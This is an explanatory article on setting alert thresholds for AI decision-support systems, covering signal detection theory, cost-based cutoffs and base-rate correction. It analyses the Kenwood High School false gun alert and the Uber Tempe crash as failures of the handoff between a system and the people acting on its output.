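# Choosing thresholds and other settings for AI systems whose outputs people act on

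## What does a threshold do, and where would it go if the machine decided alone?

Many AI systems inform decisions that people make. A hospital's software estimates each patient's risk of sepsis and alerts a nurse; a bank's software rates card payments and passes the suspicious ones to a fraud analyst. The nurse and the analyst are *operators*, the people who receive a system's output and decide what to do about it. The *handoff* is the point where the output reaches them. Engineers also use that word for the moment when a machine in control, such as an autopilot, gives control back to a person.

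Such a system usually computes a *score*, a number that expresses how likely or how strong the thing it is looking for is in each case. Somebody then has to choose a *threshold*, the score at or above which the system raises an alert or recommends action. Below it, the system stays silent. The theory for choosing thresholds, signal detection theory, grew out of work on radar and electronic signals in the 1940s and 1950s, and psychologists, radiologists and weather forecasters later adopted it. It gives a clear answer for where to set the threshold when a machine acts on its own flags. Human operators complicate that answer a good deal, but the complications are hard to follow without understanding the simpler case.

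### Four outcomes from one cutoff

Swets, Dawes and Monahan (2000), in *Better Decisions through Science*, explain the idea with a test for glaucoma, an eye disease that tends to go with high fluid pressure in the eye. In their invented figures nobody with a pressure below 10 has the disease and everybody above 40 does, while readings in between occur in healthy and diseased eyes alike. Suppose a clinic sets its threshold at 20. A diseased patient who reads 20 or more is a *hit*, and one who reads less is a *miss*. A healthy patient who reads 20 or more is a *false alarm*, and one who reads less is a *correct rejection*. (Medical papers call these true positives, false negatives, false positives and true negatives.)

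Two rates describe the result. The *hit rate*, which medicine calls sensitivity, is the share of real cases that the system flags. The *false alarm rate* is the share of harmless cases that it flags, or one minus specificity in medical terms. At a threshold of 20, the imaginary clinic has a hit rate of 90% and a false alarm rate of 50%. This pair of rates is its *operating point*. A threshold of 10 would find almost every case but send a great many healthy people for treatment. At 35, the clinic would flag very few healthy people and miss more than half of the sick.

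A better test would ease this trade-off but not remove it. In airline passenger screening, the scores of dangerous and harmless people will overlap however accurate the algorithm is, according to the *Scurich SDT project Final Report* (2022) from CREATE, a homeland-security research centre at the University of Southern California. Where scores overlap, moving the threshold reduces one kind of error only by increasing the other.

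### How far apart the scores lie

The amount of overlap needs its own measure, separate from the threshold. O'Brien and Feldman, in *Signal Detection Theory and Methods for Evaluating Human Performance in Decision Tasks*, borrow the example of a telephone that may or may not be ringing while the stereo is on. The stereo alone produces varying amounts of phone-like sound, and a ring adds a fixed amount. The ring is easier to detect when that fixed amount is large compared with the variation in the music. *Discrimination*, written d′ ("d-prime"), measures this as the distance between the average scores of real and harmless cases, divided by the standard deviation of the scores. O'Brien and Feldman also apply it to machinery, where an engineer has to judge whether a set of temperature readings comes from a working cooling system or a failing one.

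If both groups of scores follow bell curves of equal width, anyone can work d′ out from a single operating point. The formula, which *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* sets out, is

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

where z turns a proportion into a number of standard deviations. Swets, Dawes and Monahan (2000), in *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions*, their longer review for specialists, give two possible settings for reading mammograms. The strict one catches 80% of cancers and flags 20% of healthy women, the lenient one catches 95% and flags 50%. The authors leave it to the reader to judge whether these are equally accurate. By the formula d′ is 1.68 for the strict setting and 1.64 for the lenient one, so they are very nearly the same detector with the threshold in a different place. The lenient setting finds 15 more of every 100 cancers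 and alarms 30 more of every 100 healthy women, and no measure of accuracy can settle whether that is a good trade.

The *ROC curve* (short for "receiver operating characteristic", a term from radar) plots the hit rate against the false alarm rate for every possible threshold. It rises from the bottom left, where the threshold is so strict that the system flags nothing, to the top right, where the system flags everything. The area under the curve runs from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for a perfect system, and it equals the chance that a random real case scores higher than a random harmless one. A d′ of 2 corresponds to an area of about 0.92. Swets and colleagues report that figure for one of three HIV blood tests in wide use in the 1980s, so a d′ of 2 is realistic for a decent but fallible test.

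Separating discrimination from the threshold matters because either can go wrong without the other. In the 1970s the US Air Force took 149 metal specimens to 17 bases and had technicians inspect them for cracks, 121 using ultrasound and 133 using eddy currents, another imaging method. Swets and colleagues report that the operating points were spread over almost the whole graph, with false alarm rates from zero to nearly one. Some of that spread came from differences in skill, since average accuracy differed enormously between bases. But a good part of it arose because nobody had told the technicians how much evidence they needed to report a crack.

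### Base rates, and scores that mean what they say

A patient who has just had a positive test doesn't want to know the hit rate. They want to know the chance that the test is right, and that depends on a further number, the *base rate*: the share of all cases in which the thing sought is present. The share of alerts that are correct is the *predictive value*. When the base rate is very low, even a good detector has a terrible predictive value, simply because there are so many harmless cases to raise false alarms about. The US Federal Aviation Administration once considered a detector of plastic explosives with a hit rate of 95% and a false alarm rate of 5%. Swets and colleagues cite an estimate that in normal operation it would raise 5 million false alarms for every bomb it found. (Working backwards, that assumes a bomb in roughly one bag in 95 million.)

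Some scores already have the base rate built in. A *calibrated score* can be read as a probability. About 30% of the cases scored 0.3 are real, just as it should rain on about 30% of the days when a good forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain. Eye pressure isn't calibrated, since a pressure of 30 is not a probability. Calibration is also different from discrimination. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (Flores, Smith and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a forecaster who announces the long-run average every day. That forecast is perfectly calibrated but useless, because it doesn't distinguish rainy days from dry ones.

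### The cost rule

Now suppose the machine acts alone, its scores are calibrated, and correct decisions cost nothing. Take a case with probability *p* of being real. Flagging it is a mistake only if the case is harmless, so the expected cost of flagging is (1 − *p*) × C(false alarm). Letting it pass is a mistake only if the case is real, so the expected cost of silence is *p* × C(miss). Flagging is the cheaper choice when the first quantity is smaller than the second, and a line of algebra turns that into the rule:

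flag when *p* > C(false alarm) / [C(false alarm) + C(miss)]

If a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/21, or about 4.8%, so the machine should flag even a case that is 95% likely to be harmless. Similarly, Elkan (2001) remarks in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* that a bank can be right to refuse a large card payment that is probably legitimate.

The rule can also put the threshold above one half. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026) studies whether to allocate a donated kidney in the normal order or out of sequence. In its main results, wrongly keeping a kidney in sequence counts as twice as bad as wrongly taking it out, so the model keeps a kidney in sequence only when the probability that it belongs there reaches two thirds.

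The threshold depends only on how many times worse a miss is than a false alarm. People can often say how many false alarms they would accept to avoid one miss, even when they could not put a number on the harm of either. The rule can also be used in reverse, to find the ratio behind an existing threshold. Some cardiologists have suggested considering statins once predicted risk reaches 7.5%, and *Quantifying the added value of new biomarkers* calculates that this threshold implies that missing a future case is about 12 times worse than misclassifying someone who would have stayed well.

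To drop the assumption that correct decisions cost nothing, we can replace the cost of a false alarm with its extra cost over a correct rejection, and the cost of a miss with its extra cost over a hit. *From Confidence Scores to Decision Consequences* (2026) does this for atrial fibrillation, a heart rhythm disorder that can lead to strokes. When the assumed stroke probability is higher, a missed case does more harm, so the system should require less evidence to flag one. The best threshold is 0.381 at a stroke probability of 2.5%, 0.293 at 3.7%, and 0.218 at 5.5%.

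Costs can also differ from case to case, and the threshold then changes with them. In Elkan's card example, the bank gains 20 dollars by refusing a fraudulent payment and loses 20 dollars by refusing a legitimate one, because that annoys the customer. If it approves a fraudulent payment, it loses the whole amount, and if it approves a legitimate one, it earns 2% of the amount. The bank should therefore refuse a payment of 100 dollars when the probability of fraud is above about 15%, and a payment of 1,000 dollars when it is above about 4%.

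There is an equivalent form for scores that are not probabilities. For any score, the *likelihood ratio* is how many times more common that score is among real cases than among harmless ones. The rule then becomes:

flag when the likelihood ratio > [(1 − base rate) / base rate] × [C(false alarm) / C(miss)]

Swets and colleagues credit this result to Peterson, Birdsall and Fox, who derived it for electronic signals in 1954. It is equivalent to the probability rule, because multiplying the likelihood ratio by the odds given by the base rate produces the odds that the case is real. The practical difference is that the probability form includes the base rate in the score, while the likelihood-ratio form includes it in the threshold.

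Both forms assume that the flag *is* the decision. When a person decides, a threshold optimised for the machine alone can make the final decisions worse, as Gadala, Strigini and Ayton (2021) warn in *Improving Human Decisions by Adjusting the Alerting Thresholds for Computer Alerting Tools*.

### A worked case

In a hypothetical example, a screening system looks at 1,000 cases, of which 20 (2%) are real and 980 are harmless. Its d′ is 2. A false alarm counts as one unit of harm and a miss as 20.

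The odds against a case being real are 980 to 20, or 49 to 1. Missing a real case is 20 times as bad as flagging a harmless one, and dividing 49 by 20 gives a likelihood ratio of 2.45. The machine should therefore flag any case whose score is at least 2.45 times as common among real cases as among harmless ones. If the harmless scores follow a bell curve centred on 0 and the real ones a bell curve centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1, the likelihood ratio at a score *x* is e^(2*x* − 2), which reaches 2.45 at *x* = 1.45. About 71% of real cases and 7.4% of harmless ones score above that.

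So on average the machine catches 14.2 of the 20 and raises 72 false alarms. About 16% of its alerts are right. The total cost is 188.5, made up of 72.3 for the false alarms and 20 for each of the 5.8 misses. Flagging nobody would cost 400, and flagging everybody would cost 980.

No other threshold does better at these costs with this detector, even though five alerts in six are wrong and the system misses almost 6 of the 20 real cases. A manager who finds the misses unacceptable might ask for a hit rate of 95%, which the machine can reach by lowering the threshold to *x* = 0.36. It then catches 19 of the 20 cases, with 354 false alarms. The predictive value falls to 5% and the total cost rises to 374, which is barely better than switching the system off. Each extra case caught brings about 59 more false alarms, but the manager had valued catching a case at only 20.

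### Costs that nobody chose

Every threshold is the best one for some judgment of how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm. Choosing a target such as "catch 95%" therefore commits its user to one such judgment, even if nobody has examined it. In the worked case, the 95% setting would be right if a miss were 178 times as bad as a false alarm. The table gives the same calculation for some popular shortcuts.

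| Setting | Flags cases with a probability of at least | Caught, of 20 | False alarms, of 980 | Alerts that are right | Total cost | Would be best if one miss cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cost rule | 4.8% | 14.2 | 72 | 16% | 188.5 | 20 false alarms |
| Youden's index | 2% | 16.8 | 155 | 10% | 219 | 49 false alarms |
| Cutoff of 0.5, or highest accuracy | 50% | 3.4 | 1.6 | 69% | 333 | 1 false alarm |
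| Hit rate of 95% | 0.6% | 19 | 354 | 5% | 374 | 178 false alarms |
| Flag nobody | none | 0 | 0 | no alerts | 400 | |

The cutoff people are most likely to adopt without noticing is 0.5. Scikit-learn, a widely used Python library for machine learning, hard-codes it in the standard command for predicting a class. The library's documentation, *Tuning the decision threshold for class prediction*, warns that this is "most certainly not ideal for most use cases" and shows an insurance example in which the best cutoff is around 0.02. With calibrated scores, a threshold of 0.5 also gives the highest *accuracy*, the share of decisions that are correct. Maximising accuracy means treating a miss and a false alarm as equally bad.

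This works badly for rare conditions. At a cutoff of 0.5, the machine in the worked case is 98.2% accurate but misses more than 16 of the 20 real cases. Flagging nobody would be 98% accurate, while the setting with the lowest cost is only 92% accurate. Yet researchers rely heavily on accuracy. In *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025) used a language model to review 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences. Accuracy was the most common measure for yes-or-no classifiers at two of them, the machine learning conference ICML and the fairness conference FAccT, where more than half of the papers used it. The third, a health conference, favoured the area under the ROC curve. They observe that optimising for accuracy in criminal sentencing treats wrongful imprisonment and wrongful release as equally bad, which few legal systems would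 accept.

The usual shortcut in medicine is to pick the threshold that maximizes *Youden's index*, the hit rate minus the false alarm rate. William Youden, who proposed it in 1950, wrote that it treats the two errors as equally undesirable. *A note on Youden's J and its cost ratio* (Smits, 2010) shows that this is true only when exactly half of the population has the condition. The index gives equal weight to a percentage point of hits and a percentage point of false alarms, but in the worked case the first is 0.2 of a hit and the second is 9.8 false alarms. Anyone who uses the index there is therefore treating a miss as 49 times worse than a false alarm. The resulting total cost of 219 isn't terrible, but only because 49 is fairly close to the worked case's actual ratio of 20.

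Smits also works through an invented test with three possible cutoffs and equal costs for both errors. The strictest cutoff is best when 25% of people have the condition, and the middle one is best when 75% do. Youden's index picks the middle cutoff both times. Using it amounts to treating a miss as three times as bad as a false alarm in the first population but only a third as bad in the second, and it is hard to imagine a doctor wanting that. Smits says that an oncologist presumably does not mind a missed lung cancer more in women than in men just because fewer women have the disease.

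Smits objects only to using the index by default. In mass screening for a rare disease, where a positive result only means a visit to the doctor, the health service may want the heavy weight the index puts on misses. But the default is easy to adopt, since scikit-learn's tool for tuning a threshold maximises *balanced accuracy* unless the user asks for something else. Balanced accuracy is the average of the hit rate and the correct rejection rate, and it peaks at the same threshold as Youden's index.

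### When the base rate changes

A system tuned in one place is often used somewhere with a different base rate. Suppose the screening system moves to a population where only 0.2% of cases are real, while d′, the costs and the threshold stay the same. Out of 1,000 cases, it now catches an average of 1.4 of the 2 real ones and raises 74 false alarms. The predictive value drops from 16% to 2%, and the total cost is 85. Flagging nobody would cost 40, so using the machine is now worse than not using it, even though its hit rate and false alarm rate haven't changed. Resetting the threshold to *x* = 2.61 for the new base rate lowers the cost to 34. The machine then raises about 5 alerts per 1,000 cases and catches roughly one real case in four.

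If the base rate rises to 10% instead, the old threshold catches 71 of 100 real cases, 52% of its alerts are right, and the cost is 647. The best threshold is now much more lenient, at *x* = 0.60. It catches 92 of the 100 cases and lowers the cost to 408, but it raises 247 false alarms, and only 27% of its alerts are right. The share of alerts that are right is lower at the better setting, which is a reason not to judge a system by that share.

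With calibrated scores the cutoff itself stays at 1/21 throughout. What changes is the probability that belongs to each case, and if the software keeps reporting the old probabilities they are no longer calibrated. Elkan proved how to correct them, and *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* gives the same correction in terms of odds:

new odds = old odds × (odds at the new base rate / odds at the old base rate)

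A case that scores 0.30 where the base rate is 2% should score about 0.04 where the base rate is 0.2%. That moves it from well above the cutoff of 1/21 (about 0.048) to just below it.

Skipping this step can cause many false alarms. Medical models often learn from data with a far higher proportion of positive cases than a clinic will ever see, as Flores and colleagues note. Suppose the screening system had learned from data that was half positive. Applying the 1/21 cutoff directly to its uncorrected scores would produce 677 false alarms out of 980 harmless cases. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) makes the general criticism that methods built on the cost rule depend heavily on accurate probabilities, which seems right. The correction also assumes that only the mix of cases has changed, and that real cases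 and harmless cases each look the same in the clinic as in the training data. If patients in the new clinic come in with milder disease, the odds formula won't fix the scores.

The HIV blood tests of the 1980s are a real-world case of the same neglect. Manufacturers had set the thresholds for screening donated blood, where a false alarm meant discarding one pint. According to Swets and colleagues, the thresholds didn't change when clinics began using the tests to diagnose people, for whom a false alarm means fear and further testing. Nor did they vary between groups with very different infection rates, from an estimated 30 per 100,000 among low-risk blood donors to 45,000 per 100,000 among visitors to methadone clinics. If the consequences of each kind of error were the same for every group, the best likelihood-ratio threshold would range from about 3,000 for the donors to nearly 1 for the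 clinic visitors. Among one company's employees, with a base rate of 0.3%, even a positive result on both the screening test and the confirmatory test left only a 13% chance of infection, so about six in seven of the people told they had HIV did not have it. Swets and colleagues reported in 2000 that better confirmatory tests had since made such false diagnoses rare.

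## How do handoffs between an AI system and its operators go wrong?

A badly chosen threshold is only one way an alert can cause harm. On 20 October 2025, armed police handcuffed and searched a 16-year-old outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, after a gun detector misidentified his bag of Doritos as a firearm. The school district's safety staff had cancelled the alert 17 minutes before the first officer arrived. In a fatal 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, a test car's software detected an emergency but didn't warn the person in the driver's seat until a second later. Investigators reconstructed both events in enough detail to show where each handoff failed and whether a different setting would have helped.

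### Kenwood High School, minute by minute

Omnilert, a security company in Virginia, sells the detector as Gun Detect. It searches footage from a school's existing cameras for objects that look like guns. According to *What is Omnilalert?* (Matthews, 2026), detections that reach a set threshold go first to Omnilert's own monitoring staff, who decide whether to pass them on to the school district. Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) describes what should happen next. Trained staff in the district's Department of School Safety either validate the alert and call the police, or cancel it, and then no one takes further action. Principals and other staff also receive the alerts and cancellations, but only "for awareness purposes".

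At 7:04 p.m. the software flagged Taki Allen, who was outside with friends after football practice. An Omnilert reviewer verified the image and forwarded it within seconds because it "closely resembled a gun being held", a company spokesperson told The Baltimore Banner, a local news outlet. Fifteen people received the notification, five in the school system and ten in the county police department.

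Between 7:05 and 7:06, the district's executive director of school safety, a school safety manager and a police liaison officer reviewed the alert and cancelled it. The arrangement had worked well so far. The software and one human reviewer had let a false alarm through, but the next reviewers caught it within two minutes.

Meanwhile the principal, Kate Smith, had opened the alert from a text message. According to The Baltimore Banner's account of a later investigation by Maryland's inspector general for education, Smith followed the link to the video, paused it and enlarged the image. The inspector general found that zooming in this way on a phone could cause someone to miss the cancellation message. Smith reported noticing the message only after watching the video, trying to reach safety staff and speaking to police, who by then had cleared the grounds.

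At 7:17, eleven minutes after the cancellation, the principal reported the alert to the school resource officer, the police officer assigned to the school. The students who sued allege that the report included a screenshot of the original footage. If so, the officer had a copy that a cancellation could not update. Because the school day was over, the officer called the local precinct. The first police arrived at 7:23, responding to a report of "a suspicious person with a weapon".

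The message became much more definite between the principal and the precinct, although nobody had any new evidence. Omnilert's reviewer had seen something that resembled a gun, but the police were looking for a person who had one. *School's AI Surveillance System Flagged Student's Bag of Doritos as a Gun* (Simpson, 2026) retells the students' account, in which eight officers, several with guns drawn, handcuffed and searched all four teenagers. When the officers found no weapon, one remarked, "It's the Omnilert." The students say that these officers had not seen the cancellation.

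### Who had the authority to decide?

Omnilert and the school district both said that the technology had worked as intended. That is a fair description of the software and its reviewers in the first two minutes, since the design relies on people to weed out doubtful images and they did. But the system failed if it includes everyone who receives its alerts. Omnilert's spokesperson maintained that the object looks like a gun to most people, even when they know it isn't one. Allen, who saw the image when police showed it to him, said it looked like a bag of chips. Outsiders can't judge because the company, citing its privacy policy, hasn't released the picture.

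The district also changed its account of the rule. Its spokesperson first said the principal had followed protocol by alerting the school officer, but later said administrators should deal directly with central security staff. If the spokesperson got the rule wrong, it is hard to blame a principal for not knowing it when there might be a gunman outside.

Officials told the inspector general's investigators that principals and other administrators had attended in-person training before the system went live, but the district could not produce attendance logs, and the inspector general could not confirm the claim. The district had held only a few meetings about the alerts and had given no individual training. According to WMAR's *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color*, the inspector general also found that the district loses control over alert notifications once the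 police are involved. The safety office therefore had the authority to cancel an alert within the school system but could not reliably stop a police response that someone else had started.

The inspector general recommended that the district review how many people receive alerts, that staff use Omnilert's app instead of text messages so that everyone sees the same display, and that school executives and police train twice a year. The district accepted the recommendations and said it had already retrained all administrators.

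Charles County, also in Maryland, offers some support for sending alerts to fewer people. The district uses Omnilert but sends alerts only to its security team. "Principals are not security experts," its security director, Jason Stoddard, told The Baltimore Banner. Stoddard reported no false positives, but he presumably wasn't counting toy weapons, since he also described the team contacting parents when a flagged student turned out to have one. Charles County is also a much smaller district, and one district's experience can't show how much limiting the alerts helped.

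Allen's family suspected racial bias, since he is Black. The inspector general found none, saying the software responds to moving objects and doesn't consider race. That reasoning is incomplete, because a detector can ignore race and still make more mistakes about some groups than others. Allen's grandfather also asked whether the principal would have called the police about white students, which a test of the software alone could not answer.

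On 17 November 2026 the four teenagers sued Omnilert, the county, its school board and individual school and police officials. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, which represents them, alleges in *Lawyers' Committee Files Lawsuit on Behalf of Black Students Detained and Searched* (2026) that school officials knew the system regularly produced false alerts, and that they lacked adequate protocols to keep cancelled alerts from bringing out armed police. The complaint goes further and claims that the district had "no standards or protocols" against false alerts (quoted in Griffith, 2026, *Students sue Baltimore County schools after AI weapons detection mistook chips*). That claim is hard to reconcile with the review that cancelled this alert, although a rule that people don't know or follow offers little protection. The students want damages and a court order stopping the district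 and police from using Omnilert until they have proper verification and training. No court has ruled on these allegations.

### Tempe: the last six seconds

The software at Kenwood advised people, who then acted. In the other kind of handoff, the software acts and a person is supposed to take over when it fails. This was the arrangement in Tempe, where Uber's Advanced Technologies Group was testing a Volvo fitted with its own automated driving system. Shortly before 10 p.m. on 18 March 2018, the car was driving itself when it hit and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road away from any crosswalk. The sequence below comes from the US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). Lidar is a sensor that measures distance with laser light.

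| Seconds before impact | The car's software | The operator |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 6 | | Looks down towards the centre console, where she had put her phone |
| 5.6 | Radar detects the pedestrian and classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 | Lidar detects an unknown object, which the software treats as stationary | Looking down |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Classification alternates between vehicle and unknown object, either stationary or travelling along the next lane | Looking down |
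| 2.6 to 2.5 | Now a bicycle, first stationary, then travelling along the next lane | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Unknown object, partly in the car's lane; the software plans to steer around it | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Bicycle, fully in the car's path; the software recognises an emergency and a one-second delay begins | Looks up about 1 second before impact |
| 0.2 | The delay ends, an alert sounds and the software plans a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
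| 0.02 | | Turns the steering wheel |
| 0 | Impact at 39 mph | |
| 0.7 after impact | | Brakes |

The changes of label mattered because the software discarded an object's earlier positions whenever it reclassified the object. Without that history, it either treated the woman as stationary or predicted her direction from the label. It treated a bicycle in a traffic lane, for example, as likely to travel along the lane. Uber's engineers had also not provided for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. The car tracked her for more than four seconds without predicting that she would walk in front of it.

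Uber called the one-second delay "action suppression". It began when avoiding a crash would require braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, about 0.7 g, or increasing the braking faster than the system allowed. During that second, the software held off braking while it checked the hazard and looked for another path, or until the operator took control. Uber told the NTSB that it feared false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently when there was no need. The fear was reasonable, because in 25 of the 37 crashes and incidents involving its self-driving test cars over the previous year and a half, another vehicle had rear-ended the test car.

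Uber was relying on the operator as the main safeguard in an emergency, but the system did not alert her when the one-second delay began. If a crash was still avoidable after the delay, the car would brake as hard as its limits allowed. If not, it would sound an alert and slow down gently. Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to make an unavoidable collision less severe.

The delay probably made less difference than the missed prediction. Based on the recorded speeds, the car was about 22 metres from the woman when the delay began. By a rough calculation, braking at once within the limits then in force would have lowered the impact speed from 39 mph to about 33 to 35 mph, because braking could build up only slowly. With the looser limit that Uber adopted after the crash, braking at once would have lowered it to the low 20s. That is a large improvement for a pedestrian, but it requires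 both removing the delay and loosening the limit.

### How much time does a person need?

A takeover can work only if the time left before the harm is longer than the time a person needs to look, understand and act. The Tempe records give a rough idea of how long this operator needed. About 19 minutes before the crash, she took control three seconds after the system alerted her that it was disengaging. In the crash itself, she turned the wheel about one second after looking up and did not brake until 0.7 seconds after impact. The alert came 0.2 seconds before impact, too late to be useful as a warning. An alert at the start of the delay would have been little better, since she looked up almost immediately after that point.

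The Volvo had a factory-installed collision warning and automatic brakes. Uber's setup switched them off whenever its own software was driving, partly because the two radar systems might interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement. Its system would have warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and started braking at 1.4 seconds. Even if the driver did nothing, the simulated braking avoided the pedestrian in 17 variations and slowed the car to less than 10 mph before it hit her in the other three. Volvo assumed perfectly working sensors, so the real result might have been worse. The warning alone might not have been enough, because this operator had taken more than 2.5 seconds over the earlier, routine takeover.

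The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. Her phone was streaming a television show, and she had spent 34% of the time that the car was moving looking down towards the console. She would have had a clear view of the woman from at least 5.6 seconds before impact, and the NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. An operator who waited for an alert would have had only a fifth of a second.

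Uber's design worked only with the first kind of operator, and the company had made it less likely that its cars would have one. It had cut the crew of each car from two people to one in autumn 2017, and it rarely checked the video from the driver-facing camera. The NTSB described prolonged distraction as "a typical effect of automation complacency" and listed Uber's failure to guard against it as a contributing factor in the crash.

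When testing resumed in December 2018, Uber had removed the delay, allowed hard braking to soften a collision and left Volvo's safety systems switched on. It had also restored the second crew member and installed a chime that sounds when the driver looks away for several seconds. The company reported no increase in false alarms without the delay, but it was testing at no more than 25 mph on a one-mile loop, so its report is weak evidence about the 45 mph roads where it had wanted the delay.

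### Six kinds of handoff error

Speaking to The Baltimore Banner about Kenwood, county councilman and former fire chief Julian Jones said that really bad outcomes have "multiple failure points". Both cases had several failures, and it helps to separate them because they need different fixes.

| Error | What defines it | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong output accepted | The system is wrong, and the operator treats it as right | Omnilert's reviewer forwards the image of the Doritos bag as a likely gun |
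| Right output ignored | The output is correct and arrives, but the operator gives it too little weight | School staff disregard a real emergency alert after too many minor ones |
| Changed status does not reach everyone | Somebody corrects or updates an output, while others act on the old version | The principal reports an alert that the safety office has cancelled |
| Unclear authority | People don't know who may act on an output or cancel it | The principal reports the alert to an officer, although the decision belongs to the safety office |
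| Meaning misread | The operator takes an output to mean something other than what it means | A resemblance to a gun becomes a report of a person with a weapon |
| Too little time | The output is correct and clear, but comes too late to act on | The Tempe alert sounds 0.2 seconds before impact |

The absence of a warning is also an output, and the Tempe operator accepted a wrong one for several seconds when she left the driving to a car that gave no sign of trouble. Experimenters study the acceptance of wrong outputs as automation bias and the rejection of correct ones as disuse.

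The same act can involve more than one error, and asking which corrections would have prevented it helps tell them apart. If the principal had seen the cancellation, they presumably would not have made the report to the school officer, so one error was a failure to pass on a changed status. But a principal who knew that only the safety office could call in the police would not have made the report even without seeing the cancellation, so the authority was unclear as well. Fixing either problem might have been enough that evening. If only the phone display were fixed, though, a principal could still call the police during the two minutes before a cancellation.

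Two of these errors can look alike from outside, as the 2022 school shooting in Uvalde, Texas, shows. The school's emergency alert system, Raptor, did not use AI. *Uvalde school's alert system hampered by poor Wi-Fi and desensitized staff* (Bruggeman, 2022) reported that an investigation found that frequent alerts had desensitized staff and poor Wi-Fi had made the system less effective. A teacher who disregards an alert and a teacher who never receives it may both leave a door unlocked. Sending fewer minor alerts could help the first teacher but not the second, who needs a better network.

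### Which errors can a threshold repair?

Moving the threshold directly affects the first error, the system's own mistake, but only by trading false alarms against misses. At Kenwood that trade looks unattractive. The students allege that the software gave a 90% probability that a gun was present. If that score was calibrated, then under the cost rule, suppressing the alert would make sense only if a false alarm were more than nine times as bad as a missed gun. Few schools would weigh the two that way, even after seeing what a false alarm can lead to.

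There is good reason to doubt that the score was calibrated. Matthews reports the inspector general's finding that Omnilert's monitoring filtered out 96% of the objects its software initially flagged. Of the alerts that then reached the district, fewer than 1% required it to notify the police. At those rates, 10,000 initial detections would lead to 400 alerts for the district and fewer than 4 for the police. The students cite the inspector general's investigation for their claim that more than 99% of alerts were false. That claim is overstated, because some alerts concerned replica guns or objects that deserved a closer look. Even so, very few of these alerts could have had a true 90% chance of showing a real gun. If the software often gave such high scores, correcting the scores should come before reconsidering the threshold.

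Omnilert also faces a lawsuit from a student injured in a shooting at Antioch High School in Nashville in January 2025. The student alleges that Omnilert's system did not identify the gunman's weapon before he fired, and that the company failed to disclose how camera placement, lighting, distance and visibility limit the system. No court has established those claims either. If the cameras never had a usable view of the gun, the system would not have detected it even with a lower threshold.

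A higher threshold can make people less likely to ignore correct alerts, because they receive fewer of the needless ones that lead them to stop responding. It cannot fix a lost cancellation, unclear authority or a misread message. At Kenwood, a higher threshold would have given staff fewer chances to make those mistakes, but the next alert would still have gone to the same 15 people under the same poorly understood rule. With less practice, they might have handled it worse. It would help if cancellations replaced the original alert on every screen, everyone knew which single office was responsible for calling the police, and messages stated plainly whether anyone had confirmed a weapon.

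Designers can partly fix the problem of too little time by lowering the alert threshold or shortening the delay before an alert, because evidence often builds up gradually. In Tempe, this could have gained only limited time, because the software placed the woman entirely outside the car's path until 1.5 seconds before impact. However, Uber could have used separate thresholds for warning the operator and for braking. A needless chime does far less harm than a needless emergency stop, so the chime should sound on much weaker evidence. Uber's fear of false alarms justified some caution about braking but was a poor reason to delay the warning.

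## Why can the best threshold change when a person makes the final decision?

The argument for giving Uber's warning chime its own threshold applies wherever a person decides whether to act on an alert. The errors that matter are the ones that remain after the person decides, because a false alarm the person dismisses does little harm and a miss the person catches does none.

In *Systems with Human Monitors*, Sorkin and Woods (1985) considered automated factories, flight decks and power plant control rooms, where an automatic monitor watches a process and a human operator checks what it reports. They treated the machine and the operator as two detectors in series. Designers usually choose the threshold that gives the machine the best hit and false alarm rates on its own, but the analysis showed that this will not give the best results for the pair, because the right threshold also depends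 on what the operator does with an alert. Gadala and colleagues illustrate the danger with a smoke alarm tuned to detect the faintest trace of smoke. It might go off so often that people ignore it, and more of them could then die in fires than with a less sensitive alarm.

To find the best threshold for an AI system and its operator together, we need a model of how the operator makes decisions. The standard one is the *contingent cutoff* model, which Robinson and Sorkin published in 1985. In this model, the operator requires less evidence before acting if the system gives an alert, and more if it doesn't.

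### What an alert should change

In the worked case, 20 of 1,000 cases are real, the screening system has a d′ of 2, and a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm. Suppose an operator with a d′ of 1.5 also examines every case, and that the operator's evidence is independent of the machine's. Among real cases, the operator's impression is then no stronger when the machine's score is high, and the same is true among harmless cases. The operator's impressions average 0 for harmless cases and 1.5 for real ones, with a standard deviation of 1 in each group.

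An operator working without the machine should follow the same cost rule as any other detector, with the same likelihood-ratio threshold of 2.45. The operator then catches 11.2 of the 20 real cases and raises 87 false alarms, at a cost of 263, compared with 188.5 for the machine alone.

The machine gives the operator one more piece of information before they look at a case. It flags 71% of real cases and 7.4% of harmless ones, so an alert is 9.6 times as likely for a real case as for a harmless one. An alert reduces the odds against a case being real from 49:1 to about 5:1. If there is no alert, which happens in 29% of real cases and 93% of harmless ones, the odds against rise to about 156:1.

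The operator applies the same cost rule to these new odds. Writing β for the likelihood ratio that the operator's own evidence must reach, the two standards are:

β after an alert = [(1 − base rate) / base rate] × [C(false alarm) / C(miss)] × [machine's false alarm rate / machine's hit rate]

β after silence = [(1 − base rate) / base rate] × [C(false alarm) / C(miss)] × [(1 − machine's false alarm rate) / (1 − machine's hit rate)]

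When the bell curves have equal width, each β corresponds to a cutoff at ln(β)/d′ + d′/2 on the operator's scale, where d′ is the operator's own sensitivity.

| | Operator alone | After an alert | After silence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Odds against the case being real | 49 to 1 | 5 to 1 | 156 to 1 |
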